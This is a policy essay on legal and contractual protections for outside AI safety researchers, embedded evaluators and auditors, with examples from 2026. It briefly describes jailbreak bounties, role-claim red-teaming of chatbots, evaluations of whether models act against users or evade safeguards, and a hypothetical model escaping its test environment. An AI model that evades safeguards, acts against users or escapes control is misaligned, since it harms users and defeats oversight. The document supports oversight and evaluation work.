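A company's own policy is the quickest protection to create and the easiest to change. Companies can also adopt a shared text, such as the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which HackerOne (2026) launched on 20 January. Companies that adopt it recognise good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant "limited exemptions" from restrictive terms of service, and support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorised work. The safe harbour applies only to AI systems the company owns or controls.

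Unlike Anthropic's policy, the text covers attempts to get round safety measures. But it does not add any system to a company's programme, so a company could display the badge while its programme lists only its website. Neither HackerOne's guide nor its announcement mentions suspended accounts. A researcher might argue that an exemption from the terms rules out a suspension for breaking them, but a drafter should state this explicitly.

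HackerOne switches on its older safe harbour for security research by default in new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Once they do, only HackerOne's staff can switch it off. The launch announcement listed Anthropic as a HackerOne customer but did not name any company that had adopted the AI safe harbour. In the May 2026 record of Anthropic's programme, the field for it is blank. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes the framework as voluntary and contrasts it with the tighter control that OpenAI and Anthropic keep over outside testing.

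The EU's Code of Practice has the strongest wording of the four. Under Measure 3.5 of the European Commission's text, signatories give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market. The evaluators may also see the model's written reasoning, where it exists, and test the version with the fewest safeguards. A company is exempt if it shows that the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed the Code's process.

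Signatories may not take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the findings. Those few words cover both lawsuits and accounts. The evaluators must meet five conditions:

- They do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission.
- They do not intentionally access or use sensitive user data in violation of EU law, and they delete any that they come across.
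- They do not deliberately use their access to do anything that seriously endangers the public.
- They do not use their findings to threaten anyone.
- They follow the company's published disclosure procedure, which cannot hold up publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings, except in exceptional cases.

The companies also agree not to train their models on the evaluators' questions and answers without permission. This protects the validity of the test as well as the evaluators, because a model that has learned the answers to one test may pass it but fail another.

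The weakness of this protection is that it seems to cover only evaluators the company has accepted, since the ban on retaliation appears directly after the rules on choosing them. Signatories must publish their selection criteria, but the Code does not say how many evaluators are adequate. It also defines "independent" strictly, as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, so a university laboratory that relies on a developer's grants might not qualify.

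The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 28 full signatories in April 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. Most signatories are too small for the safety chapter to matter, as its drafters expected it to cover models from only about 5 to 15 companies. Signatories can use their adherence to the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that retaliates against an evaluator weakens that case, but Measure 3.5 itself gives the evaluator no remedy.

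Only legislation can bind a company that has not promised researchers a safe harbour. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) report that several companies said they would not change their practices until the government compelled them. They ask Congress to start from Section 9 of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill that would create a safe harbour for social media research, and extend it to generative AI. They do not supply wording for the extension. Their draft text is for a separate recommendation to widen a Defense Department bug bounty to cover "unsafe model behaviors" as well as security flaws. That bounty concerns models the military is bringing into its operations, so it would not protect someone testing a consumer chatbot.

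| | Anthropic's security policy | HackerOne's AI text | EU Code, Measure 3.5 | Extended federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Anthropic | Companies that choose it | Signatories with the most advanced models | All companies within the law |
| Harmful answers from a model | Excluded | Covered, if the programme lists the model | Covered, if linked to a systemic risk | Covered, if Congress drafts it broadly |
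| Lawsuits | Promise not to sue | Promise not to sue | No legal retaliation | Legal immunity |
| Accounts | No promise | Limited exemptions from terms | No technical retaliation | Depends on the drafting |
| Longest delay before publication | No limit | No limit given in the guide | 30 business days, with exceptions | Depends on the drafting |
| Who judges good faith | Anthropic | Both sides, then best practices | Not specified | Probably a court |

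### Reporting a flaw that several companies share

Protection is of limited use if a researcher has nowhere to send the result. HackerOne lists *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper about flaws in general-purpose AI, among the recommendations its text follows. The paper calls for standard flaw reports, company disclosure programmes with a broad scope, and better coordination when one flaw affects many developers.

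The complaints that Longpre and colleagues had collected a year earlier show why a standard report would help. Companies change or retire models while researchers are still studying them, and outsiders often cannot tell whether the model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it. A useful report would therefore record the model's version, the date, the settings, the exact prompts, how often the bad result recurred and who it could harm. The company could then try to reproduce the result without first having to ask the researcher for these details.

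A disclosure programme sets out where to send a report and a timetable for handling it. Software security also has a shared catalogue of numbered flaws, known as CVEs, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. OpenAI assigns these numbers to security flaws in its products, but its policy excludes jailbreaks, false statements and other problems with a model's behaviour. It directs people to separate channels for those.

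Coordination is the least developed of the three. When a flaw affects several AI services, Anthropic asks the researcher to send each company its own report, and it promises never to restrict reports to others. But in the same policy, it asks researchers not to reveal even the existence of a flaw in its systems to a third party without written notice. Together, these terms let a researcher tell OpenAI about its own flaw but not that Anthropic has the same one. A neutral coordinator who received all the reports would also be a third party. A safe harbour should let researchers disclose flaws to such a coordinator, who could warn companies the researchers had not tested and set a single publication date.

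### A university team finds dangerous medical advice

Suppose a university team asks the chatbots of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta how much of a common painkiller someone with liver disease can safely take. All four recommend a dangerous amount in a few conversations.

The team needs little protection to ask ordinary questions. But it also wants to know whether the warnings disappear when the user claims to be a nurse, and it plans to run 2,000 automated conversations with each model. That may break the companies' terms. Anthropic's security policy would not protect the team, because it excludes what the models write. Under HackerOne's text, the team could start at once with any company that had adopted the text and listed its chatbot as covered.

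To use the EU Code, the team would have to apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google separately, and could not apply to Meta at all. Its topic, dosing errors, is not one of the four systemic risks the Code names, which are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The European Commission's text also mentions public health, but a further risk counts only if it is specific to the most advanced models' abilities, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale. Much weaker models also get doses wrong, so a company could reasonably decide that the research does not qualify.

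On the third day, one company's automated filter suspends the team's account. A promise not to sue does not cover this. If the team had been accepted under the Code, it could complain of technical retaliation, though the company might answer that an automated suspension is not retaliation. Longpre and colleagues' wording would help the team more, because it would require the company to restore the account once it became clear that the research was in good faith, whatever had triggered the suspension.

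Once the account is restored, the team finishes its tests and writes to all four companies on the same day. OpenAI might accept the report under its case-by-case rule, since a wrong dose leads directly to user harm. But it also wants discrete steps to fix the problem, and outsiders who cannot see how the company trained the model may have little to propose beyond a warning message. Anthropic would take the report by email. The four reports have no shared number, and unless the team tells them, none of the companies will know that the others have the same problem.

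The team then has to decide how long to wait. The Code's 30 business days come to about six weeks, and the usual 90 days to almost 13. Both periods are meant to give the company time to repair a flaw before publication helps attackers. Here no attacker is involved, and patients may follow the bad advice every day the team stays silent. A warning that chatbots give unsafe doses to people with liver disease endangers nobody, and the team should be free to issue it within days, even if the full data come later. Drafters who borrow a waiting period from software security should add an exception for flaws that hurt people using the product normally.

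After publication, one of the companies calls the study misleading and has a lawyer write to the university. HackerOne's text helps if that company had adopted it, because a later disagreement cannot undo the protection. The Code also protects publication by evaluators whom the company had accepted. Then the maker of a health app built on one of the models, which has promised the team nothing, threatens to sue. Under HackerOne's text, the model's developer would have to support the researchers if the claim concerned authorised work, but it is unclear from the announcement whether this includes paying their lawyers. Only a statute could give the team a defence against everyone. The team would have had no protection against Meta at any stage unless Meta had made a suitable promise of its own.

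### Impostors and attackers

Companies worry that criminals will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that someone who causes harm or ignores the disclosure rules never qualifies, so malicious use remains as risky as before. This is convincing for lawsuits, because a safe harbour would not protect a fraudster who used a model to write scam emails and reported nothing.

Accounts are different, because suspension can stop harm while it is happening. If a company had to investigate before suspending an account, an impostor might keep access for days longer. Klyman and colleagues go too far when they write that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks". It is better to let the company suspend first and require a quick review afterwards, even though an honest researcher would lose a few days. To get the account back, an impostor would have to give a name, explain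 the project and produce records of it, so most would presumably open a new account instead.

The other worry is that attackers will learn from published flaws. Klyman and colleagues answer that foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway, and that without testing nobody else would know about them. This is plausible for well-funded states but less so for an amateur who could copy a working prompt from a paper. The argument also depends on the company being able to fix the flaw once it knows about it, which is harder with a model than with ordinary software. A jailbreak that worked on several companies' models could stay dangerous long after the first company blocked it.

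Readers need to know that a safeguard failed, how often it failed and what kind of harm could follow, but they seldom need the prompt, so researchers can often leave out the dangerous details. The Code lets a company extend the 30 days if publication would materially increase the systemic risk. This exception seems right, but the Code does not say who decides when it applies, so a company could invoke it too readily. The neutral reviewer who settles disputes over accounts could also settle disputes over this exception.

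### Approval beforehand or judgement afterwards

A company can avoid most of these problems by approving testers in advance. Approval gives both sides certainty, and it can come with better access. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, accepted applicants test the latest protected model for free and can earn up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of forbidden questions. The programme focuses on biological threats, where a tester's results could be dangerous if misused. OpenAI runs a similar programme on biological threats, which requires an application and a non-disclosure agreement.

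In return, the company controls who tests and what they can say. Participants in the Anthropic programme may tell people that it exists and that they belong to it, but they may not reveal a jailbreak without the company's express consent, even after the company has fixed it. The programme is therefore a poor source of information for anyone but Anthropic.

A company that selects its own outside testers can also end up with a friendly group without deliberately rejecting critics, just by answering the people it already knows. OpenAI chooses the members of its network of outside testers and decides which of them to call on, and CyberScoop found that some may work as little as five to ten hours a year. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI makes it easier to get into its programmes. Some applicants to companies' access programmes never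 hear back.

Letting someone other than the company choose the researchers would help. Under one option in the safe harbour paper, universities and nonprofits would approve researchers, give them traceable access keys, and be responsible for any misuse. Meta has already worked with the University of Michigan in this way to give researchers access to social media data. The paper concedes that the arrangement fails if companies accept only a few partners or leave out the more critical ones.

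Judging conduct afterwards keeps testing open to everyone, including people no company would have thought to invite. But researchers must then work without knowing whether a reviewer will later agree that the test was proper. A dated plan would reduce that uncertainty. Longpre and colleagues suggest registering research in advance as part of an appeals process. Registration need not require permission. A researcher could file the question, methods and accounts involved with a university or another outside body, and start the same day. If a filter later closed an account, the plan would be good evidence of what the researcher meant to do.

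For most research, including the study of medical advice, registration and a fast appeal should be enough. Requiring approval makes sense where a successful test would produce something dangerous, such as usable instructions for a pathogen, or where the researcher needs a version of the model without its safeguards. Even then, someone outside the company should choose the testers, and the agreement should let them publish that a safeguard failed while keeping the method secret.

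## Giving contracted evaluators and auditors access and independence

A developer can also contract with outside evaluators, either by choice or because a law requires it. These evaluators may see unreleased models and training records and talk to the people who built the models, which researchers with ordinary accounts cannot do. But they depend on the company for access, usually for permission to publish details, and sometimes for payment. If the company dislikes their findings, it can decline to renew the contract rather than sue.

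Such arrangements became more common in the autumn of 2026. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors some governments place inside banks. Sam Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI. But each contract still determines what these evaluators see and how they report it because, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges, no standards yet exist for either.

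### The terms that decide what the public learns

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, these organisations may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). This is much less access than employees have, since they can follow a concern from one team to another. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he welcomes the work and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners.

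METR's part shows how the scope of a contract limits what an evaluator can find. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It sets its own priorities within that run, but the assessment will miss misbehaviour in any other run. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot too. As a result, Apollo may be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would catch them if they did.

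Time limits also affect what evaluators can examine. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) provides for six people to work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its team six weeks to judge how well the company's own tests capture behaviour such as deception. Six weeks may be enough to review a set of tests, but not to follow a model from early training to release.

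Under an unusual confidentiality term, Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If the logs don't show this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may tell the public that OpenAI declined, but not what the engineer said.

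The rule keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of the reports. It may also make engineers more guarded, because Apollo has to put the claim to OpenAI to confirm it, and OpenAI may be able to guess who made it. SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the people an employee can safely report a danger to, so the engineer could not count on that law for protection.

OpenAI may also ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and which questions it could not assess. It calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the pilot. With these explanations, readers know when something is missing and will not mistake the omission for a finding that nothing was wrong.

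The contract also needs to settle what happens after an evaluator reports unfavourable findings. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods. Dispute resolution can help during a contract, but it does little for an evaluator whose contract ends on time and whom the company never hires again.

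### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The fullest test of deep access so far took place at Anthropic, with METR as the evaluator. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It is funded mainly by donations and accepts no money from AI companies, though they give it extensive free use of their models.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about AI speeding up AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR access to far more information.

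METR's staff worked on the new assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the equivalent of about two and a half people's full-time work and interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR called its access unprecedented. The access included measurements from different stages of training, the computing power each stage used, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

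METR's access was limited. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself. METR could therefore check Anthropic's interpretation of the data much more thoroughly than the data itself. Nothing suggests that the figures were wrong, but an evaluator who never runs the model would struggle to notice errors in them.

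In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Part of the estimate comes from a score that combines a model's results on many benchmarks. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

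METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for a majority of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, but said this was substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. In informal Slack polls, they said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR was right to give this little weight, because an engineer who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the training run.

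### What the August report left out

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had acknowledged that AI was speeding up the company's research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less reassuring. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

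The public sentence was arguably accurate, since the central estimate was below two, so a ban on false statements like the one in SB 53 would have been hard to apply to it. The sentence misled readers by leaving out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. Only someone who had seen both versions could point out the omission.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that they appeared to have crossed it.

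Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. METR may have influenced the decision, but the reasons given in the filing do not show that it did.

The assessment also gave the public information about unreleased models. Those models' scores make it less plausible that Anthropic's progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace, which someone could argue from the released models alone. METR's position as an outsider added some credibility too, because it had no product to sell and some of its staff had not expected so large a speed-up.

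Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. According to METR, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed. Mowshowitz said the missing material included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress, which anyone forecasting the next year would want to see.

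Readers can therefore examine the benchmark analysis themselves, but have to trust METR about most of the rest. METR admitted that this was "much more than would be ideal". It also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent team might have read it differently.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that, except where noted, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. In the autumn, METR saw more information than it had in the spring, but could show readers a smaller share of what mattered to its conclusions.

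### Why developers want to review reports first

Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa's account of an Associated Press report, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the missing details had commercial value and could speed up competitors' research. AP (2026) circulated METR's main finding widely that same day.

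Developers want to review evaluators' reports before publication partly out of self-interest, but review also has a safety argument behind it. If a report explained which methods had doubled a company's pace, it could speed up less careful competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that some information could help malicious actors. Review also lets a company correct mistakes before they spread, for example when an evaluator has misread a chart or doesn't know that another team has fixed the problem. Without any right to review, developers would probably show evaluators less.

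These reasons justify a review for secrets and errors but not a veto over conclusions. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot block their publication. But a company that can remove evidence could still change how persuasive the conclusions look without altering them, by cutting the evidence for an alarming conclusion and keeping the evidence for a comforting one. No public evidence suggests that Anthropic did this, but readers cannot rule it out on their own.

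A contract could reduce that risk by giving the company 30 days to propose redactions and by letting someone outside both organisations settle disputes. It could also require the full report to go to a government office with the staff and security to handle it. The public would still see only part of the report, but someone with no stake in either organisation could check the rest. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic's information. A duty to file the unredacted report would work faster and would not depend on a committee taking an interest.

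### Audits in Illinois and verifiers in Congress's draft

METR's access depended on Anthropic's agreement. From 1 January 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require yearly independent audits, so a developer could no longer avoid all outside scrutiny by declining to invite it. The act sets rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, and it provides for published reports.

The two rules about auditors are hard to satisfy together. Few people can judge whether a test of a frontier model was good, and many of them have worked for a developer, hope to, or have friends who do. If Illinois interprets its conflict-of-interest rule strictly, companies may struggle to find a qualified auditor, but a loose interpretation may allow auditors who are too close to the people they audit.

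An audit also differs from an assessment like METR's, which asked how fast AI was speeding up research, a question no law required Anthropic to answer. An auditor who checks a company against its own safety framework can establish that it broke a promise, but will find little to criticise if the framework promises almost nothing. In Illinois, the duty to have a framework starts on the same day as the audits, so the first auditors will judge companies against commitments that are new or newly binding there.

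At the federal level, the Great American AI Act draft would rely on licensed verifiers, which would give the government power over them. If a verifier approved every company it examined and one of the approved models then escaped, the licensing authority could revoke the verifier's licence, whereas a developer would have had no reason to complain. But a licence shows only that a verifier was competent when it applied, so the authority would have to re-examine some of the verifiers' work to know whether they were still doing it properly.

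The draft's three-year preemption of state AI laws could also end the Illinois audits before they had produced much, since it seems clearly to cover an audit duty written only for frontier developers. The federal scheme would then replace the state's instead of adding to it, which makes the strength of the federal verifiers more important.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A company that can choose its auditor has reason to prefer a lenient one, and auditors who want more work will know this. Even if nobody asks for a favourable report, strict auditors lose clients over time, leaving mostly lenient ones in the market.

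Anthropic has acknowledged a version of this problem. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting company, to evaluate its models, while stating that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so a finding that frightened customers away from frontier models could hurt more than one part of its business.

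According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned the idea down, which is some evidence of its independence. But its findings will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Such work may make models safer, but the public may learn little from it.

The best evidence on how to make auditors more independent comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there used to choose and pay their own auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the regulator to assign auditors at random, pay them from a central pool and have some of their measurements repeated. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut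 their pollution.

All three changes could work for AI audits. A state could charge developers a fee, pay auditors from the fund and assign them itself. Repeating the measurements would be harder than taking a second reading from a chimney, because whether a safeguard is adequate is a matter of judgement. But a second team could rerun a sample of the tests, and would often notice if the first team had left out the awkward ones.

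An evaluator can lack independence even if it takes no money from the developer. METR takes none, yet Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a building that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Bank supervisors, by contrast, do not need the bank's permission to stay.

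The last point is the strongest. METR's record partly answers the concern about social ties, since friends of the company would have been unlikely to publish the May review, and even less likely to publish the November one. METR also kept its access in the summer despite its adverse findings. But Anthropic could accept both reviews without delaying a product, so it is still unknown how the company would treat an evaluator whose report stopped a release.

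Rotating evaluators and requiring a waiting period before they could take a job at the company would both help with ties that form during the work. Both measures have drawbacks in a field this small. A new team needs months to learn how a developer's systems work, and the developer will know exactly which parts the team doesn't yet understand.

### Protecting an evaluator who reports badly

SB 53's whistleblower chapter does not protect evaluation firms, so a company can drop one for warning the Attorney General. The company's next transparency report would have to state how far outside evaluators took part, but the company could meet that requirement by hiring a more agreeable firm.

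Illinois's SB 315 has the same gap. It will require companies to hire auditors without clearly protecting those auditors from being replaced for doing their job, and the state's general Whistleblower Act does not protect an independent firm that loses a client for this reason.

Article 4 of the EU's Whistleblower Directive extends protection to companies and other legal entities that a whistleblower works for, and Article 19 counts the early cancellation of a contract for services as retaliation. If an employee of a testing firm reports a violation of the AI Act and the developer cancels the firm's contract in response, the firm may have a claim. It is much less likely to have one if it only published an unwelcome benchmark result, or if the developer waited for the contract to expire.

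An honest evaluator would need four protections, and existing rules supply each of them only in part:

| Protection | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to publish | METR and Apollo can disclose that redactions affected their findings | The developer can still withhold most of the evidence |
| Right to report to authorities | The EU AI Office accepts reports from contractors | SB 53 and SB 315 do not protect evaluation firms |
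| No loss of access after adverse findings | The EU directive covers some cancelled contracts | Non-renewal, and findings that involve no violation |
| Limits on liability | Federal immunity for confidential reports of suspected crimes and other violations | Reports of lawful dangers, and published reports |

The evaluator should be free to publish any passage the developer has not objected to within a fixed review period. Otherwise, a slow legal department could delay a warning until the model was already on sale.

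The right to report matters most when waiting is dangerous. If an evaluator discovers in the second week of a four-month pilot that a model is likely to escape its test environment, a public report in month five would come too late. The contract should let the evaluator tell a named authority at once, with whatever confidential details the authority needs, and no company should be able to remove this right through negotiation. A statute would protect this right better, because the evaluators with the least bargaining power are the most likely to accept a contract without it.

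Giving evaluators access for a fixed term is better than guaranteeing it permanently, because a permanent guarantee would protect incompetent evaluators. The developer could end the term early only for a serious breach, such as leaking secrets, and an outside reviewer would decide whether one had occurred. If the developer chose not to renew, it would have to publish its reasons, and the evaluator could reply. For compulsory audits, the state could assign the next auditor.

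Liability is the hardest of the four to get right. A developer could sue an evaluator for revealing too much, and accident victims could sue it for approving a dangerous model. Small nonprofits could not survive a long case of either kind. The developer could remove most of the first risk by promising not to sue over a report that had passed the agreed review. Limiting the second risk calls for more caution, because the fear of being sued is one of the few things that make a lenient auditor careful. A legislature could limit damages for honest mistakes while leaving auditors fully liable for approvals they knew to be false or gave without doing the work.

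## Testing whether the protections add information

All of these protections have drawbacks, such as leaked secrets, wasted investigations and legal bills, so a legislature needs a way to tell whether the public learns anything from them. That depends on how much a report, or the lack of one, should change an outsider's mind. The calculation below uses illustrative figures because nobody has measured the real ones for AI developers.

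### What a report or a silence is worth

Suppose 20% of companies are hiding a serious problem, and someone falsely reports a problem at 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 companies, 200 are hiding a problem, and the other 800 produce 40 false reports.

If insiders report a real problem 10% of the time, the 200 companies with real problems produce 20 true reports. The chance that a company with a report has a real problem is then 20 in 60, or 33%. Of the 940 companies with no report, 180 have a real problem, which is 19%, so the absence of a report barely changes the original estimate of 20%.

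| Chance that insiders report a real problem | Chance of a false report | Chance of a problem after a report | Chance of a problem after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 33% | 19% |
| 70% | 5% | 78% | 7% |
| 70% | 20% | 47% | 9% |

The general rule is Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the chance of a problem before any news, *r* the chance that someone reports a real problem, and *f* the chance of a false report, then:

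Chance of a problem after a report = *pr* ÷ (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Chance of a problem after silence = *p*(1 − *r*) ÷ (*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

The strength of a report as evidence depends on the ratio of *r* to *f*, while the value of silence depends mostly on *r* if false reports are fairly rare.

In the dispute over who should have protection, opponents of broad scope worry about false reports. The bottom row shows that the worry is justified, since a report is much less informative there than in the row above. But the bottom row is still better than the top one on both measures. If broader protection raised *r* from 10% to 70%, false reports would have to exceed 35% before a report became less informative than under the narrow rule.

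Broader protection may not raise *r* much. Suppose four people on a safety team know about a problem, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 34%. If six engineers and contractors also know and have the same protection, that chance rises to 65%. This assumes they decide independently, which is too optimistic for people who fear the same employer. More people can also raise more false alarms, although an office that investigates reports can filter out many of them. If it dismissed three-quarters of the false reports in the bottom row and none of the true ones, the probability that a remaining report is true would return to 78%.

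When reports are confidential, the public learns almost nothing from silence, although the government office that receives the reports still learns a great deal. If insiders report 70% of real problems, the false-report rate stays at 5%, and one report in five becomes public, a public report still means a 78% chance of a problem. Without a public report, the chance is now 18%, because most true reports remain confidential.

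### Two resignations in autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

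In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) points out that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. Coxon argued that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

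Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (2026). The Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached 100 million people within two days.

Anthropic had already published risk reports, and its leaders had often warned of catastrophe, so Coxon mainly added his own judgement. The reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, was arguably more informative. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, which is also an opinion. But he added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", which describes the state of work he oversees.

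Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) concludes that the two never disagreed about the facts. That seems right, and it suggests that Coxon had not exposed anything the company was trying to hide. Amodei also called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman backed him, but nothing shows that either did so because of Coxon.

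SB 53 would have given Coxon little help if he had stayed. It does not protect posts on X, and a pretraining researcher may not count as a covered employee.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI is more directly relevant to company documents. He had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). On 3 October, after three and a half years at the company, he published an essay in The Atlantic arguing that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough".

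Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the employee's main argument. He argued that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, but that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. His example was the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had disclosed in July. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster.

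According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. That week OpenAI also shelved the launch of a model called Astra, which had failed the company's own safety tests. Constantin does not connect that decision with Robinson.

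Few people were better placed than Robinson to know whether a system card had left out an awkward result. The passages that Constantin and Bot Mutiny quote criticise the company's speed and culture but do not mention any such omission. This is mildly reassuring about the system cards, but a duty of confidentiality usually continues after someone leaves a company, and it might well cover the details of an unpublished test.

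Two researchers had left in a similar way earlier in the year. HeraldNet reports that Mrinank Sharma, resigning from Anthropic, wrote about "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and that Zoë Hitzig of OpenAI said she had lost faith that the company still wanted to support her work. Both gave reasons for leaving but said little that an investigator could check.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

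Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

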